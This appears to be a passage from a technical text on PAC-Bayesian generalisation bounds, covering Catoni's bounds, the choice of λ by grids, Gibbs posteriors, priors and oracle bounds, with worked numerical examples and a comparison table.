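The same proof gives two variants of the bound. The first applies to a single predictor drawn from Q, with the log density ratio replacing the divergence, as in the linear bound. In the running example, the log ratio is 25 at the centre of the Gaussian posterior. If a draw has that log ratio and an empirical risk of 0.05, the upper limit on its risk at β = 1 is 0.119. The second variant is a lower limit on the Gibbs risk, which follows because the moment is also 1 for negative β. At β = −1, this lower limit is 0.016, with a separate failure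 probability of δ.

### The kl divergence as a supremum

The kl bound contains no λ, yet it is closely related to the family of bounds just derived. For fixed q and p between 0 and 1, the derivative of C_β(q, p) with respect to β is

pe^(−β)/(1 − p + pe^(−β)) − q.

The fraction is the success probability of a coin after its probability of success has been multiplied by e^(−β) and the two probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. It falls as β rises, so C_β(q, p) is concave in β and has its maximum where the fraction equals q. Solving for β gives

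β* = ln(p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))),

which is positive when p > q. At β*, the quantity 1 − p(1 − e^(−β)) equals (1 − p)/(1 − q), so

C_β*(q, p) = ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) − q ln(p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The right side is the binary divergence. Hence

kl(q, p) = sup over β of C_β(q, p).

This is the Donsker-Varadhan inequality for two coins, where f is −β for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

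It follows that a risk p above q satisfies C_β(q, p) ≤ a for every positive β exactly when kl(q, p) ≤ a. The smallest limit over all positive β is therefore kl⁻¹(R̂(Q), a), which is the kl bound without its ln(2√n) term. In the running example, this limit is 0.1107, at β ≈ 0.861, compared with 0.1173 for the kl bound. Foong and colleagues prove that, for a given sample and posterior, no other comparator in the general theorem gives a smaller limit.

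The formula for β* is the one given earlier for L, the increase in KL(Q‖P) that offsets one fewer expected training error in the kl bound. The bound in Theorem 1.2.6 depends on the data only through the sum of KL(Q‖P) and β times the expected number of training errors, so an increase of exactly β in KL(Q‖P) offsets one fewer expected error. The learner fixes β in advance, whereas L depends on the empirical risk and the divergence.

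For hand calculation, Catoni approximates the best λ by

√(2n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(R̂(Q)(1 − R̂(Q)))).

Replacing the variance R̂(Q)(1 − R̂(Q)) with 1/4 gives the best λ for the linear bound. In the running example, the approximation gives λ = 984, where the bound is 0.1112, very close to its minimum.

As the empirical risk goes to zero, the best β grows without limit and the bound tends to 1 − e^(−a). Catoni states this case at the end of a theorem about choosing λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, this limiting bound holds for all posteriors that make no training errors. With a divergence of 20, it gives 0.0227, compared with 0.0268 from the kl bound. Catoni's result extends McAllester's, which covered only the prior restricted to a set of consistent predictors.

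The monograph also contains an explicit formula for the smallest limit over λ. By the supremum identity, this limit is an inverse of kl, so the formula applies to the kl bound as well. To derive it, return to the integral of (t − q)/(t(1 − t)) that defines kl. If p ≤ 1/2, then t(1 − t) ≤ p(1 − p) for every t between q and p, so kl(q, p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p(1 − p)). Solving the quadratic gives

R(Q) ≤ (R̂(Q) + b + √(2R̂(Q)(1 − R̂(Q))b + b²))/(1 + 2b),

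where b is the right side of the kl bound. The condition R̂(Q) + √(b/2) ≤ 1/2 guarantees, by Pinsker's inequality, that p is at most 1/2. The formula gives 0.128 in the running example and 0.415 at an empirical risk of 0.3, where exact inversion gives 0.117 and 0.413. In both cases it is slightly tighter than any of the earlier formulas.

### Why λ must be fixed in advance

For a single predictor h chosen before the data, the learner may use whichever λ gives the smallest limit. Catoni's proof turns on which quantities are random. The bound fails at some λ only if the empirical risk R̂(h) lies below

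−(1/β) ln(1 − R(h)(1 − e^(−β))) − ln(1/δ)/λ

for that λ. The value of λ that makes this expression largest depends on R(h), n and δ, but not on the sample. It is unknown but fixed, so Markov's inequality at that one value covers all the others. With 1,000 examples, an empirical risk of 0.2 and δ = 0.01, Catoni finds a limit of 0.2402, at λ = 234. Hoeffding's bound gives 0.248.

When the posterior is chosen from the data, the best λ depends on R(Q) and KL(Q‖P), which both change with the sample. No single λ is best for every sample, so the proof does not justify reporting 0.1107 after the learner finds that λ = 861 is best.

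A poor guess of the divergence can loosen the bound. Suppose the learner fixes λ = 861 because a divergence of 20 seems likely, but training produces a divergence of 200 with the same empirical risk. The bound is then 0.378. The best λ would have given 0.302, and the kl bound, which requires no guess, gives 0.306.

### Choosing λ from a grid

The standard way to choose λ after seeing the data is to list K values in advance and apply a union bound over them. This adds ln K to the divergence and lets the learner report the smallest of the K bounds.

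Alquier compares two grids for the linear bound. The arithmetic grid 1, 2, …, n adds a term of ln n, which is 6.9 for n = 1,000 and raises the limit in the running example from 0.157 to 0.172. The geometric grid, which he traces to Langford and Caruana, consists of the powers of e between 1 and n. For n = 1,000 there are only seven, so the added term is ln 7 ≈ 1.9 and the limit is 0.162. For a million examples the added terms are 13.8 and 2.6, because the first grows like ln n and the second like ln ln n.

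The wide spacing of the geometric grid loosens the bound only slightly. When the best λ lies between two grid values, one of them is within a factor of √e of it. By the formula for a mistaken λ, this adds at most 13 per cent to the two terms that λ controls. Alquier also derives a single formula that holds for every λ between 1 and n by rounding each λ down to a grid value. This multiplies the divergence term by e and raises the limit to 0.234, so it is better to evaluate the bound on the grid itself.

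For Theorem 1.2.6, the grid of λ values should extend beyond n, since the best β can exceed 1. With n = 1,000, a grid of the ten powers of two from 8 to 4,096 adds ln 10 ≈ 2.30 to the complexity term. This is less than the ln(2√n) ≈ 4.15 in the kl bound, but the grid may miss the best λ. The table compares the two bounds for this n.

| R̂(Q) | KL(Q‖P) | Theorem 1.2.6, ten-value grid | kl bound |
|---|---|---|---|
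| 0 | 20 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.115 | 0.117 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 0.172 | 0.170 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 0.304 | 0.306 |

The grid gives the worse bound only at a divergence of 60, where the best λ is about 1,340 and the nearest grid values are 1,024 and 2,048. A finer grid would have a value closer to the best λ, but for n = 1,000 any grid with more than 63 values adds a term larger than ln(2√n).

Catoni uses an infinite grid, which avoids having to choose an upper limit. The grid contains α^k for k = 0, 1, 2, … and some fixed α > 1, and α^k is given failure probability δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)). These probabilities add up to δ because 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) = 1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2), so the sum telescopes. Values below 1 are unnecessary because the bound there is at least 1 whenever δ ≤ 1/e.

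Using λ = α^k adds a term ln((k + 1)(k + 2)), which grows like 2 ln ln λ. With α = 2, the best grid value for the running example is λ = 1,024. The added term is then ln 132 ≈ 4.9, and the resulting bound is 0.119, slightly above the kl bound. The comparison changes with a million examples, because the added term is 6.1 at λ = 2^20, while the kl bound's ln(2√n) term is 7.6.

### A version that holds for every λ

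The supremum identity offers a way to avoid grids. Since C_β never exceeds kl, the event on which the kl bound holds also gives C_β(R̂(Q), R(Q)) ≤ b for every β. As Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, point out, this means that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q and all β > 0 simultaneously,

R(Q) ≤ (1 − exp(−βR̂(Q) − b))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The only change from Theorem 1.2.6 is that b replaces a, which adds ln(2√n) to the divergence. (They use 2 + √(2n) instead of 2√n, which is slightly smaller for n ≥ 12.) The learner can now choose β after training. The best β, about 0.926 in the running example, gives exactly 0.1173, the value of the kl bound from which this result is derived, so the result is no tighter than that bound.

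Catoni's bound has an advantage in minimisation. For fixed β, the best posterior is the Gibbs posterior, whose density with respect to P is proportional to exp(−λR̂(h)), so a learner can alternate between updating the posterior and updating β. However, the bound is not convex in β, and Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues describe the search for its global optimum as tedious.

They then replace the remaining exponential with straight lines. The function 1 − e^(−x) is concave, so it lies below each of its tangents. The tangent with slope c, for c between 0 and 1, gives 1 − e^(−x) ≤ cx + 1 − c + c ln c. With x = βR̂(Q) + b,

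R(Q) ≤ (c(βR̂(Q) + b) + 1 − c + c ln c)/(1 − e^(−β)),

again for all Q, β and c at once. These are the tangent planes to the inverse of kl. The plane given earlier, with coefficients of 1.42 for the empirical risk and 1.54 for b, is the case in which β and c are both about 0.93. Choosing the best plane for each sample recovers the kl bound exactly.

Setting c = 1 removes the constant and leaves (βR̂(Q) + b)/(1 − e^(−β)), the looser version of Theorem 1.2.6 with b in place of a. At the best β, this is 0.122, compared with 0.136 for the PAC-Bayes-λ bound, which has the same linear form. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that their bound is tighter than the PAC-Bayes-λ bound in general. At β = ln 2, for example, its coefficients are 2 for b and 1.39 for the empirical risk, whereas both are 2 in the PAC-Bayes-λ bound with γ = 1.

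A further simplification removes β. Since β ≤ (e^β − e^(−β))/2, the coefficient of R̂(Q) is at most (e^β + 1)/2. Writing u for e^β − 1 turns the bound into

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + b + uR̂(Q)/2 + b/u.

The last two terms are smallest at u = √(2b/R̂(Q)), where they sum to √(2R̂(Q)b). Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues thus obtain R̂(Q) + √(2R̂(Q)b) + b, the same formula that the integral for kl gives.

### The bounds on one example

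Audibert expands the kl bound and Theorem 1.2.6 and finds that they agree to leading order. Each exceeds the empirical risk by about √(2R(Q)(1 − R(Q))K/n), where K is the divergence plus the bound's own logarithmic terms. McAllester's bound has 1/4 in place of the variance R(Q)(1 − R(Q)). At n = 1,000 the logarithmic terms are still large enough to affect how the tightest bounds rank.

The table gives every limit for the running example, in which n = 1,000, R̂(Q) = 0.05, KL(Q‖P) = 20 and δ = 0.05. "None" means the bound has no λ to choose beforehand.

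| Bound | λ to fix in advance | Limit on R(Q) |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester, 1999 | None | 0.2054 |
| McAllester, 2003 | None | 0.1763 |
| Linear, arithmetic grid | 1, 2, …, 1,000 | 0.1723 |
| kl through Pinsker's inequality | None | 0.1665 |
| Linear, geometric grid | Seven powers of e | 0.1623 |
| Linear, best λ | 429 | 0.1572 |
| kl through refined Pinsker, R̂ + √(2R̂b) + 2b | None | 0.1564 |
| Bernstein type, best λ | 490 | 0.1366 |
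| PAC-Bayes-λ, best γ | None | 0.1359 |
| R̂ + √(2R̂b) + b | None | 0.1292 |
| Explicit formula from Catoni, with b | None | 0.1278 |
| (βR̂ + b)/(1 − e^(−β)), best β | None | 0.1216 |
| kl with Seeger's constant n + 1 | None | 0.1214 |
| Theorem 1.2.6, infinite grid | All powers of two | 0.1186 |
| kl with 2√n, exact inversion | None | 0.1173 |
| Theorem 1.2.6, ten-value grid | 8, 16, …, 4,096 | 0.1149 |
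| Theorem 1.2.6, β = 1 | 1,000 | 0.1114 |
| Theorem 1.2.6, best λ | 861 | 0.1107 |

The last two limits are valid only if the learner chose that λ before seeing the data. Setting λ = n is a reasonable choice to make in advance, and here it is close to the best one. But with a divergence of 200, it would have given a limit of 0.354, well above the kl bound's 0.306.

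## The posterior that minimises the bound

Because a PAC-Bayesian bound holds for all posteriors at once, a learner can look for the posterior that makes it smallest. When λ is fixed in advance, the posterior that minimises Catoni's linear bound has an explicit formula. McAllester's bound and the kl bound have minimisers of the same form, so minimising either bound only requires a search over one number.

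### The Gibbs posterior

Only two terms of the linear bound depend on Q, so the task is to minimise R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ. Take the identity behind the Donsker-Varadhan formula with f(h) = −λR̂(h). The reweighted prior is

Q_λ(h) = P(h) exp(−λR̂(h))/Z_λ, where Z_λ = E_P[exp(−λR̂(h))],

and the identity, divided by λ, becomes

R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ = −(1/λ) ln Z_λ + KL(Q‖Q_λ)/λ.

The last term is zero only when Q = Q_λ, the Gibbs posterior. The sum of the other two terms then takes its smallest value, −(1/λ) ln Z_λ. Any other posterior makes the bound larger by exactly KL(Q‖Q_λ)/λ. Unlike the Z in the common proof, Z_λ contains no unknown risks, so a learner can in principle compute it.

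The minimum value is called a free energy, a term from statistical physics. A physical system at temperature T occupies each state with probability proportional to exp(−energy/T), and this distribution minimises the free energy, which is the average energy minus T times the entropy. Here the empirical risk is the energy, 1/λ is the temperature and −KL(Q‖P) replaces the entropy. The Gibbs posterior stays close to the prior at high temperature and concentrates on the predictors with the lowest empirical risk as the temperature falls.

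*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two predictors of equal prior weight, whose empirical risks on 500 examples are 0 and 0.5. With λ = 100, the Gibbs posterior puts all but about e^−50 of its weight on the better predictor. The free energy is (ln 2)/100 ≈ 0.007. Adding λ/(8n) = 0.025 and, for δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ)/λ ≈ 0.030 gives a bound of 0.062.

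Theorem 1.2.6 has the same minimiser, as *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (2026) states in a lemma, because it increases with βR̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/n. At the Gibbs posterior with λ = βn, it becomes

R(Q_λ) ≤ (1 − (δZ_λ)^(1/n))/(1 − e^(−β)).

Alquier warns that λ matters more for the Gibbs posterior than for a predictor chosen another way. If a learner picks the predictor with the fewest training errors, a bad λ loosens the bound but does not change the predictor. The Gibbs posterior depends on λ, so a loose bound can lead the learner to choose a λ whose posterior predicts badly.

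### Between the prior and the best fit

As λ rises from zero, the Gibbs posterior moves from the prior towards the predictors that fit best. The derivative of −ln Z_λ is R̂(Q_λ), and the derivative of R̂(Q_λ) is minus the variance of R̂(h) under Q_λ. The empirical risk therefore never rises with λ, and integrating gives

−ln Z_λ = ∫₀^λ R̂(Q_t) dt and KL(Q_λ‖P) = ∫₀^λ (R̂(Q_t) − R̂(Q_λ)) dt.

The divergence is the area between the empirical risk curve and its final value. It is small if the empirical risk falls early, while the temperature is still high. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, use this area to distinguish true labels from random ones. A large network can reach almost zero training error on both, but the error falls more slowly on random labels, so the area is larger.

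A quadratic model gives the typical size of the divergence. Suppose the empirical risk is quadratic in d parameters near its minimum r₀, and the prior density is nearly constant there. The Gibbs posterior is then Gaussian. Each parameter adds 1/(2λ) to the average empirical risk, so R̂(Q_λ) = r₀ + d/(2λ). The divergence KL(Q_λ‖P) is (d/2) ln λ plus a constant.

With λ proportional to n, this is the (d/2) ln n penalty of the Bayesian information criterion, a standard formula for comparing statistical models. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) studies models with more parameters than they need, where the risk stays constant along many directions in parameter space. These directions do not add to the penalty, so the coefficient of ln n can be much smaller than d/2.

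### One family for every bound

Suppose a posterior Q and a Gibbs posterior Q_λ have the same divergence from P. Since Q_λ minimises R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ and the divergences are equal, R̂(Q_λ) ≤ R̂(Q). The Gibbs posterior therefore has the lowest empirical risk among posteriors with that divergence. So if a bound depends on Q only through R̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P), and never decreases when either increases, no posterior gives a smaller value than the best Gibbs posterior.

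A matching λ may not exist if the divergence of Q is very large. Let A be the set of predictors with the lowest empirical risk, and suppose P(A) > 0. As λ grows, Q_λ tends to P restricted to A, and its divergence rises towards ln(1/P(A)). If Q has a larger divergence, P restricted to A is still at least as good, because it has a smaller divergence and the lowest possible empirical risk. The family therefore has to include P restricted to A. When the predictors in A make no training errors, this is the posterior that McAllester studied in 1998.

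All the bounds for the running example satisfy the condition, though the best λ differs between them. Picard-Weibel and colleagues extend part of the result to other divergences, for which the best posterior's density relative to P still depends on h only through R̂(h). The argument does not cover bounds that use other statistics, such as Tolstikhin and Seldin's bound, which uses the empirical variance of the losses.

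A small increase in λ that lowers the empirical risk by ε raises the divergence by λε. At the best λ, the effects of these two changes on the bound cancel. For the kl bound, this happens when λ = nL, where L is again the rise in divergence that offsets one fewer expected training error. For McAllester's bound with ln(4n/δ), it happens when λ = 2√((2n − 1)(KL(Q_λ‖P) + ln(4n/δ))). The right side of both equations also depends on λ, so a learner has to solve them numerically.

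The quadratic model with ten parameters reproduces the running example if r₀ = 0.0446 and the divergence is 20 at λ = 926. At that λ, R̂(Q_λ) = 0.05 and the kl bound reaches its minimum of 0.117. McAllester's bound is smallest at λ ≈ 473, where the posterior is less concentrated, with an empirical risk of 0.055 and a divergence of 16.6. The kl bound for that posterior is 0.119, so in this example a poor criterion for choosing λ still gives a good posterior.

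Neither bound is smallest at the prior unless all predictors have the same empirical risk, because raising λ slightly above 0 lowers the risk and barely increases the divergence. The best λ for McAllester's bound is finite because KL(Q_λ‖P) never exceeds λ. The kl bound can keep falling as λ goes to infinity, as it does with the two predictors above, where the best posterior is a point mass on the perfect one.

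*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes the kl bound as difficult to minimise, partly because it is not convex in Q. A search over λ removes much of this difficulty for a finite class, where R̂(Q_λ) and Z_λ are sums. For a neural network they are integrals over all the weights, and the bound may also have several local minima in λ.

### Alternating minimisation

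Thiemann and colleagues replace the search with two alternating steps for the PAC-Bayes-λ bound, whose parameter we write as γ. They first fix γ and take the best posterior, which is the Gibbs posterior with λ = γn. They then fix that posterior and compute the best γ with the formula given earlier. Neither step can raise the bound, so repeating them leads to a local minimum.

Whether this is the global minimum depends on the shape of the function obtained by inserting the Gibbs posterior into the bound:

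F(γ) = (ln(2√n/δ) − ln Z_{γn})/(nγ(1 − γ/2)).

Thiemann and colleagues show that F has a single minimum, which the alternation finds, if

λ² Var(R̂(h)) < 2(KL(Q_λ‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)), with the variance taken under Q_λ,

for every γ from √(ln(2√n/δ)/n) to 1. (A second inequality can replace this one.) The left side is the variance of the log density ratio ln(Q_λ(h)/P(h)). In the quadratic model it equals d/2, or 5 in the running example, while the right side is about 54.

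For a finite class with equal prior weights, they derive a condition that depends only on the empirical risks and limits the number of mediocre predictors. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and 100 predictors, at most 8 can have an empirical risk between 0.002 and 0.231 above the lowest. The condition does not limit the number of predictors that are very close to the best or much worse.

They also construct a case with two minima. With n = 200 and δ = 0.25, one predictor makes no training errors and about 2.7 million others each have an empirical risk of 0.1. Near γ = 0.49, the posterior is spread over the many mediocre predictors and the bound is 0.196. Near γ = 1, it is concentrated on the one with no training errors and the bound is 0.195. These bounds are almost equal, but the kl bound is 0.177 for the first posterior and 0.096 for the second, so stopping at the first minimum gives a much weaker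 guarantee. It is therefore worth trying several starting values and using the kl bound to compare the results.

Thiemann and colleagues found no such case in experiments on eight standard data sets. They trained many small support vector machines, each on a few random examples, and measured each machine's error on the remaining examples. F was convex every time, although the theoretical condition guaranteed a single minimum only for classes of at most 23 to 160 predictors, depending on the data. The weighted majority vote was about as accurate as one large support vector machine tuned by cross-validation.

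### Bayes' rule as a special case

Suppose each predictor h assigns a probability p(y|x, h) to every label y, and let the loss be the log loss, −ln p(y|x, h). Then exp(−nR̂(h)) is the likelihood of h, the probability it assigns to all n observed labels. With λ = n, the Gibbs posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, so it is the Bayesian posterior. Z_n is the marginal likelihood, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior.

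Germain and colleagues conclude that minimising the PAC-Bayesian bound also maximises the marginal likelihood. Bayesian statisticians choose between models by comparing marginal likelihoods. The model with the largest marginal likelihood has the smallest free energy and hence the smallest bound. This gives a frequentist reason for the Bayesian practice, provided that the learner divides δ among the models compared.

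The identity for the minimiser holds for any loss, but the minimum bounds the risk only under a further condition. The log loss is unbounded, because a predictor can give an observed label a probability close to zero. Germain and colleagues first restrict the prior to predictors whose log loss stays in an interval [a, b]. With λ = n, the linear bound then contains the term (b − a)²/8, which does not shrink as n grows. (They give (b − a)²/2, which is looser.) With λ = √n, the term tends to zero as n grows, but the resulting posterior is no longer Bayesian, because it raises the likelihood to the power 1/√n.

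They also cover some unbounded losses by replacing the interval with a limit on the exponential moment that involves a variance factor s² and a scale c < 1. The extra term is s²/(2(1 − c)), which does not shrink either. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs and a Gaussian prior, the condition requires the product of the input variance and the prior variance to be less than 1/2.

Theorem 1.2.6 has a similar gap when β stays fixed. For a loss in [0, 1], an empirical risk of 0.05 and β = 1, the bound tends to 0.077 rather than 0.05 as n grows. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) notes that the usual objective of approximate Bayesian inference corresponds to a PAC-Bayesian bound at one temperature, which need not be the best for a finite sample.

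### Temperature and noisy labels

The zero-one loss also has a Bayesian interpretation. If noise flips each label with probability η, a predictor that makes k errors has likelihood η^k(1 − η)^(n−k). The Bayesian posterior is then the Gibbs posterior with λ = n ln((1 − η)/η). With η = 0.05 and n = 1,000, λ is 2,944, about three times the 926 that minimises the kl bound in the quadratic example.

Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, show how much harm so low a temperature can do. Their learner minimises

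nH(R̂(Q)) + τKL(Q‖P), where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

over posteriors with R̂(Q) ≤ 1/2. (They write λ for τ.) The solution is a Gibbs posterior with λ = (n/τ) ln((1 − q)/q), where q is its own empirical risk. With τ = 1, this amounts to estimating the noise rate from the data and then applying Bayes' rule.

Suppose a predictor with substantial prior weight has a risk of 0.05. With τ = 1, the learner's risk can still approach 0.18 in the worst case, however much data it has. Their formula gives a limit of about 0.066 for τ = 5, and the limit reaches 0.05 only if τ grows with n. The best growth rate is roughly √n. If τ grows faster than n, the posterior stays close to the prior.

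The worst case adds an infinite list of bad predictors, each with risk r and independent errors. Each fits all n labels with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so a perfect fit appears among roughly the first (1 − r)^(−n) predictors on the list. That predictor's divergence is about n ln(1/(1 − r)), whereas the good predictor's training errors contribute nH(0.05) to the objective. The learner therefore selects the bad predictor when r is below 1 − e^(−H(0.05)) ≈ 0.18.

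A learner who minimised the kl bound would choose correctly in this case. For a bad predictor with no training errors, the right side b of the bound is about ln(1/(1 − r)), so the bound's value is 1 − e^(−b) ≈ r, the predictor's true risk. For the good predictor, the bound tends to 0.05. At the minimum of the kl bound, the corresponding τ is 2,944/926 ≈ 3.2 in the quadratic example, and τ grows like √n, up to logarithms, if the divergence stays fixed.

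The lower bounds of Zhu and colleagues also hold for a full Bayesian posterior with any fixed prior on the noise rate. They leave open whether a suitable τ would make the full posterior consistent. Such a τ corresponds to a noise prior that changes with n.

### Restricting the posterior to Gaussians

Nobody can compute Z_λ exactly for a neural network of realistic size, so most work restricts Q to Gaussians with independent weights, whose KL divergence from a Gaussian prior has a simple formula. The best Gaussian for a given λ is the one with the smallest KL(Q‖Q_λ), and using it instead of Q_λ raises the linear bound by KL(Q‖Q_λ)/λ. The restriction can also make the minimisation problem non-convex, as Thiemann and colleagues point out, so an optimiser may not find the best Gaussian.

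Missing some of the peaks of the Gibbs posterior Q_λ loosens the bound only slightly. If Q_λ consists of M equally heavy, well-separated copies of one peak, a posterior Q that matches a single copy has KL(Q‖Q_λ) = ln M. Reordering the 20 hidden units of a small network produces 20! copies, and ln 20! is about 42, or 0.0007 per example for n = 60,000.

Correlations between weights can add much more to the divergence. If two weights have correlation ρ under a Gaussian Q_λ, the best independent Gaussian has divergence −(1/2) ln(1 − ρ²) from it, which is 0.14 for ρ = 0.5. If the 15,742 weights of such a network formed pairs with this correlation, the total divergence would be about 1,130, or 0.019 per example.

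Ujváry, Flamich and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, measured the loss on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The tasks were telling odd digits from even ones, recognising digits in images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, and recognising them in the full images, each with 30,000 or 60,000 examples. The networks had 15,742 to 118,282 parameters, and the prior was a Gaussian chosen without using the data.

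To sample from the Gibbs posterior, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving over the loss surface with occasional random pushes. They ran four chains of 5,000 samples at each of several temperatures. The target was the Gibbs posterior with λ = n for a log loss capped and rescaled to [0, 1]. They then estimated −ln Z_λ from the integral of empirical risk over λ, and from it the divergence. (They argue that the trapezium rule overestimates this integral because the curve is convex. It need not be. With two predictors of empirical risk 0 and 1, the curve is concave wherever it is above 1/2. A sum that uses the left end of each interval always overestimates, because the curve never rises.)

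The table gives upper limits on their classification error, calculated from the kl bound with 95 per cent confidence. The first two columns of limits use large-sample approximations for the sampling error. The last column replaces the estimated divergence with an upper limit. The Gibbs posterior minimises nR̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P), so its divergence is at most the value of that sum for the trained Gaussian.

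| Task | Examples | Gaussian | Gibbs | Gibbs, cautious divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 30,000 | 0.143 | 0.107 | 0.142 |
| Odd or even | 60,000 | 0.145 | 0.070 | 0.118 |
| Digits, 14 × 14 | 30,000 | 0.206 | 0.181 | 0.232 |
| Digits, 14 × 14 | 60,000 | 0.199 | 0.134 | 0.192 |
| Digits, full size | 30,000 | 0.203 | 0.174 | 0.225 |
| Digits, full size | 60,000 | 0.199 | 0.127 | 0.188 |

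Restricting Q to Gaussians raises the bound by between 2.5 and 7.5 percentage points, according to the estimated divergences. The Gibbs posterior has two to three times the Gaussian's divergence in most cases, but a much lower training error. On the odd-or-even task with all the data, for example, its training error is 0.040, compared with 0.096 for the Gaussian. Doubling the data improves the Gibbs bounds considerably but barely improves the Gaussian ones.

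Ujváry and colleagues say that even their most conservative estimates show that the Gaussian approximation is inaccurate. That holds when the Gaussian limits include a larger allowance for sampling error, but compared with the Gaussian limits in the table, the cautious Gibbs limits are lower in four cases and higher in two. The samples are also correlated, and nobody can fully verify that the chains have converged.

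Another result suggests that the estimates are imprecise. For the rescaled log loss, the exact Gibbs posterior minimises the PAC-Bayes-λ bound at γ = 1, so no Gaussian posterior can give a smaller bound. Yet the bound computed for the Gaussian was smaller in three of the six cases when sampling error was accounted for more carefully. Ujváry and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the divergence, which would mean that the true Gibbs bounds are lower than those they report.

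## Choosing the prior

A learner who has already minimised the bound over posteriors can improve it further only by starting from a better prior. At the Gibbs posterior, the linear bound equals

−(1/λ) ln E_P[exp(−λR̂(h))] + λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ.

The prior P affects the bound only through the average of exp(−λR̂(h)) under P, which is determined by the probability that P gives to each level of empirical risk.

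Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove the same for most PAC-Bayesian bounds, including McAllester's and the kl bound. Their theorem applies when the bound depends on the posterior only through R̂(Q) and a divergence such as KL, and never falls when the divergence rises. It holds because, for any posterior Q, averaging the ratio Q(h)/P(h) over all predictors with the same empirical risk leaves R̂(Q) unchanged and, by Jensen's inequality, does not increase the divergence. The learner therefore loses nothing by choosing a distribution over values of the empirical risk instead of over predictors. The number of parameters matters only if it changes how well predictors drawn from P fit the data.

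Suppose predictors drawn from P fit randomly relabelled data as well as they fit the real data. The best bound is then the same in both cases. No valid bound can guarantee better-than-chance accuracy on random labels, so the bound on the real data cannot guarantee it either.

The average empirical risk under P is a poor guide to the quality of a prior. In the earlier example, the prior gave equal weight to two predictors with empirical risks of 0 and 0.5, an average of 0.25, and the linear bound was 0.062 for n = 500 and λ = 100. A prior that puts all its weight on one predictor with an empirical risk of 0.1 has a lower average but gives a higher bound, 0.155. The first prior gives the lower bound because the posterior can discard the bad predictor, which adds at most ln 2 to the divergence, whereas no posterior can improve on a prior with only one predictor.

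### How much mass good predictors need

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also show that moving prior probability to lower empirical risks never makes the best bound worse. This leads to a minimum requirement. Suppose that P gives probability m to the predictors with empirical risk below r. The most favourable case is that all of these have risk 0 and all the others have risk exactly r, so E_P[exp(−λR̂(h))] is at most m + (1 − m)e^(−λr). For the linear bound to reach a target G, the prior must therefore satisfy

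m ≥ (A − e^(−λr))/(1 − e^(−λr)), where A = exp(λ²/(8n) − λG)/δ.

When λr is large, the right side is close to A. A is smallest at λ = 4nG, where it equals exp(−2nG²)/δ.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues apply this to MNIST, with n = 60,000, a target of 1.5 per cent and δ = 0.035. They calculate that the prior must give a probability of about 5 × 10^−11 to networks that misclassify under 1 per cent of the training images. If every digit is guessed independently under the prior, the probability of an error rate below even 1.65 per cent is less than 10^−50,000. Under a far better prior, the images are already sorted into 20 clusters, each containing a single type of digit, and only the clusters' labels are guessed. The probability of such low error rates is then about 2 × 10^−20, which is still too small.

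These thresholds apply to the linear bound, which is loose near zero risk. In the cluster example, a point mass on the correct labelling makes no errors, and its divergence is 46 because that labelling has prior probability 10^−20. The linear bound is 0.020 at best, but the kl bound is 0.0009, far below the target. Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds should require less mass. With the prior that guesses every digit, however, the kl bound for a posterior that fits all the images is still 0.90, the error rate of guessing.

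The theory does not determine which predictors should receive the prior mass. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that data alone cannot settle this choice, whether one uses Bayesian or frequentist statistics. A uniform prior over all functions on a finite set stays uniform on the unseen inputs after any number of observations, as in the birthday example. Learning from past problems which functions to expect does not help either, because it is itself a learning problem with the same difficulty. They propose favouring predictors with a short description relative to the information the learner already has. Under such a prior, a divergence of 20 corresponds to a description of about 29 bits.

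### Comparing with the best predictor

The bounds so far give a guarantee on a posterior's risk but do not show whether a better predictor was available. An oracle bound compares the learner's risk with that of h*, the predictor in the class with the lowest true risk. It is called an oracle bound because only an oracle would know h*.

One such bound follows from the linear bound in expectation. The Gibbs posterior Q_λ minimises R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ on every sample, so this sum is no larger at Q_λ than at any distribution Q fixed in advance. For a fixed Q, the expected value of R̂(Q) is R(Q). Hence

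E_S[R(Q_λ)] ≤ inf over Q of (R(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ) + λ/(8n).

When the prior gives equal weight to M predictors, the best of which is h*, taking Q to be a point mass on h* and λ = √(8n ln M) bounds the Gibbs posterior's expected risk by R(h*) + √(ln M/(2n)). With M = 100 and n = 1,000, its risk is on average at most 0.048 higher than that of the best predictor. Alquier proves a version that holds with high probability, in which ln(2/δ) is added to the divergence and the terms other than R(Q) are doubled.

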